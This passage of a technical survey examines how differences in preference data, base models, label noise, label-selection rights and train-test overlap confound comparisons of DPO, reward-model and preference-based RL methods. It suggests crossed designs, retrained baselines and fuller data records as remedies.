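Djuhera and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of preference datasets discussed here. They used DPO to train eight base models on each of five datasets, with the same training settings, and averaged the scores from 14 benchmarks. The table shows five of the eight base models. TuluDPO is the collection of about 270,000 pairs released with the Tülu 3 models. "ORPO mix" is a dataset, although ORPO is also the name of an algorithm.

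| Base model | SFT only | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO mix | HelpSteer | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM 3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| SmolLM 2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 33.7 | 32.6 |

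The best and worst datasets are between 1.9 and 5.2 points apart, depending on the base model. TuluDPO comes first on all eight base models, while UltraFeedback comes second on five and the ORPO mix on three. The ORPO mix improves Llama by two points but leaves SmolLM 3 worse than it was before preference training.

TuluDPO's consistent lead doesn't show that its individual pairs are better. TuluDPO has more than four times as many pairs as UltraFeedback and includes a substantial part of it. The Llama and Qwen models had also been through SFT on data from the Tülu project, which might have suited them to TuluDPO. That can't be the main reason for the lead, because the other six models came with their own SFT and still did best when trained on TuluDPO.

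To check the labels, the researchers scored every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. In the four datasets other than the code pairs, it agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels. They take this as evidence that many pairs are labelled the wrong way round, but some of the disagreement must come from the reward model's own errors. If it errs independently on 15% of pairs, 75% agreement implies that about 14% of the labels are wrong, not 25%.

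They then built UltraMix, a filtered mixture of all five datasets that is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It beats TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The improvement is probably overstated, because an early version did badly on programming, mathematics and instruction following, and they added pairs for those tasks before testing again on the same benchmarks. Trying more base models doesn't remove this bias, since the benchmarks stayed the same.

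All of these results come from DPO, so they measure the effect of the data for only one algorithm. The datasets might rank differently under PPO or SimPO.

### Base models and data mixtures for reward models

Reward models have a similar problem, except that the base model takes the place of the algorithm. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two mixtures and on both together. The Tülu mixture has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The Skywork mixture has about 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets. These are the average RewardBench 2 scores of the best reward model for each combination:

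| Base model | Tülu mixture | Skywork mixture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Combining the mixtures beat using either alone for every base model. Some of that gain may come from having more pairs, since using only part of either mixture made the results worse.

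Qwen ranks second among the base models when trained on the Tülu mixture, last on the Skywork mixture and first on the two combined. Much of its rise comes from the Ties domain, where it scored 62.4 and 56.0 with the separate mixtures and 87.6 with the combined one. Without that jump, it would have averaged about 69 and finished well behind Llama. Ties has only 102 prompts, so a ranking of base models can depend on a small part of the benchmark.

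The two mixtures also have different strengths. Reward models trained on the Skywork mixture scored between 83 and 94 on Focus, compared with 71 to 76 for those trained on the Tülu mixture. On factuality, the Tülu models scored higher, at 69 to 75 compared with 60 to 63. GPT-4o labelled the Tülu pairs and also helped label the benchmark's factuality items, so part of the Tülu models' advantage on factuality may be agreement with the same labeller.

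The researchers did not tune every cell equally. Each cell shows the best run over several settings and seeds, and most of the early tuning was on Tülu 3 8B SFT. That base model had more chances to score well by luck and still scored lowest with both mixtures, so the true gap between it and Llama is unlikely to be smaller than it appears.

### When training and test prompts overlap

Different training sets can also overlap with the test by different amounts. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of new pairs correctly and 95% of pairs it has already seen. If a fifth of the test pairs were in its training data, it will score

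$$0.8\times 75 + 0.2\times 95 = 79\%.$$

If a method scores above 77% only because its training data included some of the test, a rival that scores 77% without having seen any of it would appear to be worse. The first method's advantage would disappear on a user's own prompts.

Malik and colleagues tried to prevent this in RewardBench 2 by using mostly unreleased prompts, which nobody could have downloaded and trained on before the benchmark came out. Developers are more likely to have trained on the safety prompts, which come from CoCoNot, an existing public dataset. Now that the benchmark is public, a developer could also train on any of it by accident.

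They also compared their prompts with 20 widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. This check addresses a different problem, which is that a reward-model benchmark may share questions with the test used on the trained policy. The two scores then agree partly because they measure the same items, so the benchmark seems to predict policy quality better than it does. Malik and colleagues raise this objection to the correctness part of PPE, which reuses questions from public tests.

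Searching for shared text catches copied prompts but can miss paraphrases and translations. It also misses training pairs made the same way as the test pairs. For instance, a training set with many rejected replies to slightly altered prompts would teach a reward model to recognise the wrong answers in Focus, even if the two sets shared no sentences.

The Skywork mixture's large advantage on Focus could come from how its pairs were selected. According to Malik and colleagues, its makers chose pairs to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks, and Focus is modelled on the harder chat section of the first RewardBench. Another possible explanation is that the mixture is good at teaching a reward model to notice off-topic answers. A test with off-topic answers made in some other way would help distinguish these explanations.

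### One task name, different labels

In control research, papers that report results on "hopper-medium-replay" all use the same recordings, but their preference labels may differ in source and number, so their scores may not be comparable.

Rajaram and colleagues show how much the labels can matter when the task, the recordings and the number of pairs all stay the same. Their method, SARA, learns one summary of all the preferred segments and rewards behaviour that resembles it. They compared it with DPPO and with Kim and colleagues' transformer. These are average normalised scores on hopper-medium-expert over eight runs, with different shares of the human labels flipped:

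| Labels flipped | Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6 | 108.1 | 80.5 |
| 10% | 78.5 | 100.3 | 85.0 |
| 20% | 68.1 | 28.9 | 85.2 |
| 40% | 53.1 | 55.1 | 83.4 |

DPPO leads SARA by 28 points with the original labels but trails by 56 when a fifth of the labels are flipped. The lead is only about 1.6 standard errors, because SARA's scores varied so much between runs, while the deficit is nearly five standard errors. Two papers comparing these methods on the same task could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used careful labellers and the other used careless ones.

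DPPO did better with 40% of the labels flipped than with 20%, so the noise level alone doesn't explain its results. Because this dataset has only 100 pairs, the results may depend a lot on which pairs were flipped.

### The right to choose which pairs to label

Even methods with equal label counts can be trained on different data. In their 2026 comparison on simulated robots, Yang and colleagues set a budget of 2,000 pairs for every method. Two of the five earlier methods, OPRL and CLARIFY, could choose which pairs to have labelled. Yang and colleagues also write that these two could query "additional feedback", but it is unclear whether those queries counted towards the 2,000.

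On the tasks where a point moves to a corner, OPRL and CLARIFY, which choose their own pairs, averaged 338 and 318, while the three methods that don't averaged 16, 24 and 102. On the two-legged walker, all five scored about the same. The choice of pairs may explain the difference on the point tasks, but so may the methods themselves. The paper includes no run of OPRL or CLARIFY with randomly chosen pairs, so the results can't separate these explanations.

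In a small test on the hopper, Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing the pairs and found that it added 20 points. That is larger than many of the gaps that papers report between methods.

Yang and colleagues compared methods that were allowed to use different data. These differences mostly put their own method, FB-PbRL, at a disadvantage, but it still had the highest average for every robot body. They are a bigger problem for anyone who uses the paper to rank the earlier methods.

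The number of labels matters less for some methods than for others. Cutting the number of labeled pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's average score on the four-legged robot by only about 10%. Subtracting the same amount from every score therefore won't turn a comparison at 2,000 pairs into one at 200.

### Running the missing experiments

The most direct remedy is a crossed design, which trains every method on every dataset. Five methods, five datasets, four settings and three seeds require 300 training runs, so few groups do this for large models. A smaller design can still be useful. If method A was trained on dataset 1 and method B on dataset 2, training B on dataset 1 as well is enough to compare them on that dataset, but whether B leads on dataset 2 remains unknown.

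An extra training run can help separate the effect of the training data from that of the base model. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on both mixtures, and it scored 76.1. Another, built on Tülu 3 70B SFT and trained on the Tülu mixture alone, scored 66.2. They also trained the Tülu model on both mixtures, and it scored 72.2, so about six points of the ten-point gap come from the added data and four from the base model. The split might be different if the base model were changed before the data, but they did not train the Llama model on the Tülu mixture alone.

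A crossed design also needs fair tuning in every cell. Djuhera and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset, which is simple and transparent but may favour datasets that happen to suit those settings. Malik and colleagues kept the best run in each cell, which avoids that problem but favours cells with more attempts. Keeping the best run but giving every cell the same number of attempts, fixed in advance, would address both problems.

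Most leading AI companies don't publish their preference pairs, so nobody outside those companies can train a rival method on the same data.

### Retrained baselines and data records

An easier approach is to retrain the older methods on the new paper's data instead of copying their published scores. Rajaram and colleagues did this for all their baselines, with eight runs each. Yang and colleagues copied DPPO's scores for the Adroit pen from the DPPO paper, and those scores put DPPO slightly ahead of FB-PbRL on the human demonstrations. When Rajaram and colleagues retrained DPPO on that dataset, it did worse than the other methods they tested. The copied score may therefore be partly due to the original experimental setup.

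Retraining can also be biased, because the people doing it want their own method to win. On the hopper replay data with the original labels, Rajaram and colleagues' retrained transformer scored 74.5, while their own method, SARA, scored 84.7. Kim and colleagues had reported 84.5 for the same transformer on the same labels, which would make the two methods about equal. With a standard deviation of 21 points over eight runs, the lower score may be due to chance. Reporting the retrained and original scores together lets readers see the discrepancy, and a large one is a reason to look for a mistake before drawing conclusions.

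Neither remedy works unless researchers record exactly what data they used. A useful record gives the dataset's version, the source of the prompts and answers, the labeller, the number of pairs before and after filtering, any overlap with the test and whether a method could request more labels. The published figures for UltraMix are inconsistent. The share of information-seeking prompts rises from 33.4% of 187,000 pairs to 38.7% of 190,000, an increase of about 11,000 pairs, but Djuhera and colleagues say they added only 3,000. They have released the annotated datasets, so others can recount the pairs.

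### Ranking recipes

A released reward model is a fixed combination of base model, data and settings. Its recipe is the procedure that produced it, which another group can repeat with its own base model. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe instead of downloading the model, which suggests ranking recipes directly.

Ranking recipes would help developers more than ranking released models does, but a recipe's position can also depend on the base model. In the grid of reward models, the Skywork mixture beat the Tülu mixture by 4.0 points with Tülu 3 8B DPO but by only 0.8 with Qwen, which is within the margin of error. A recipe ranking therefore needs results from at least two or three base models, and a developer with an unusual base model would still have to test the top few recipes. Companies that keep their data private can't take part, so the top-ranked recipe may not be the best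 one in use.

### When the whole system is the right thing to compare

It is still reasonable to compare finished systems that learned from different data. Someone choosing a chat model wants to know which one answers their questions best, and has no reason to subtract the benefit of better training data, since they get that benefit when they use the model. An ordinary leaderboard would be more useful to them than a controlled experiment that trained every model on the same mediocre preference pairs.

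Even in a comparison of systems, overlap between the benchmark and the training data makes the test unfair, because a user's own prompts won't have been in the training data. Cost also matters more than in an experiment on algorithms, so a user may reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that is cheaper to run.

A leaderboard compares whole models, so it is a mistake to treat its results as evidence about one component. If a model trained with SimPO beats one trained with DPO, and the two were trained on different preference pairs, a user can sensibly pick the winner. But a developer who switches from DPO to SimPO because of that result, while keeping the old pairs, may gain nothing, since the difference may have come from the data.

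A comparison should also consider whether a team can collect new labels, because a method that chooses its own queries can't be used with only a stored set. A robotics team with labellers on hand can use such a method and should count its better choice of pairs as an advantage. Yang and colleagues had to leave out OPRL and CLARIFY when they moved to existing human labels, although OPRL had been the best of the earlier methods on the four-legged robot.
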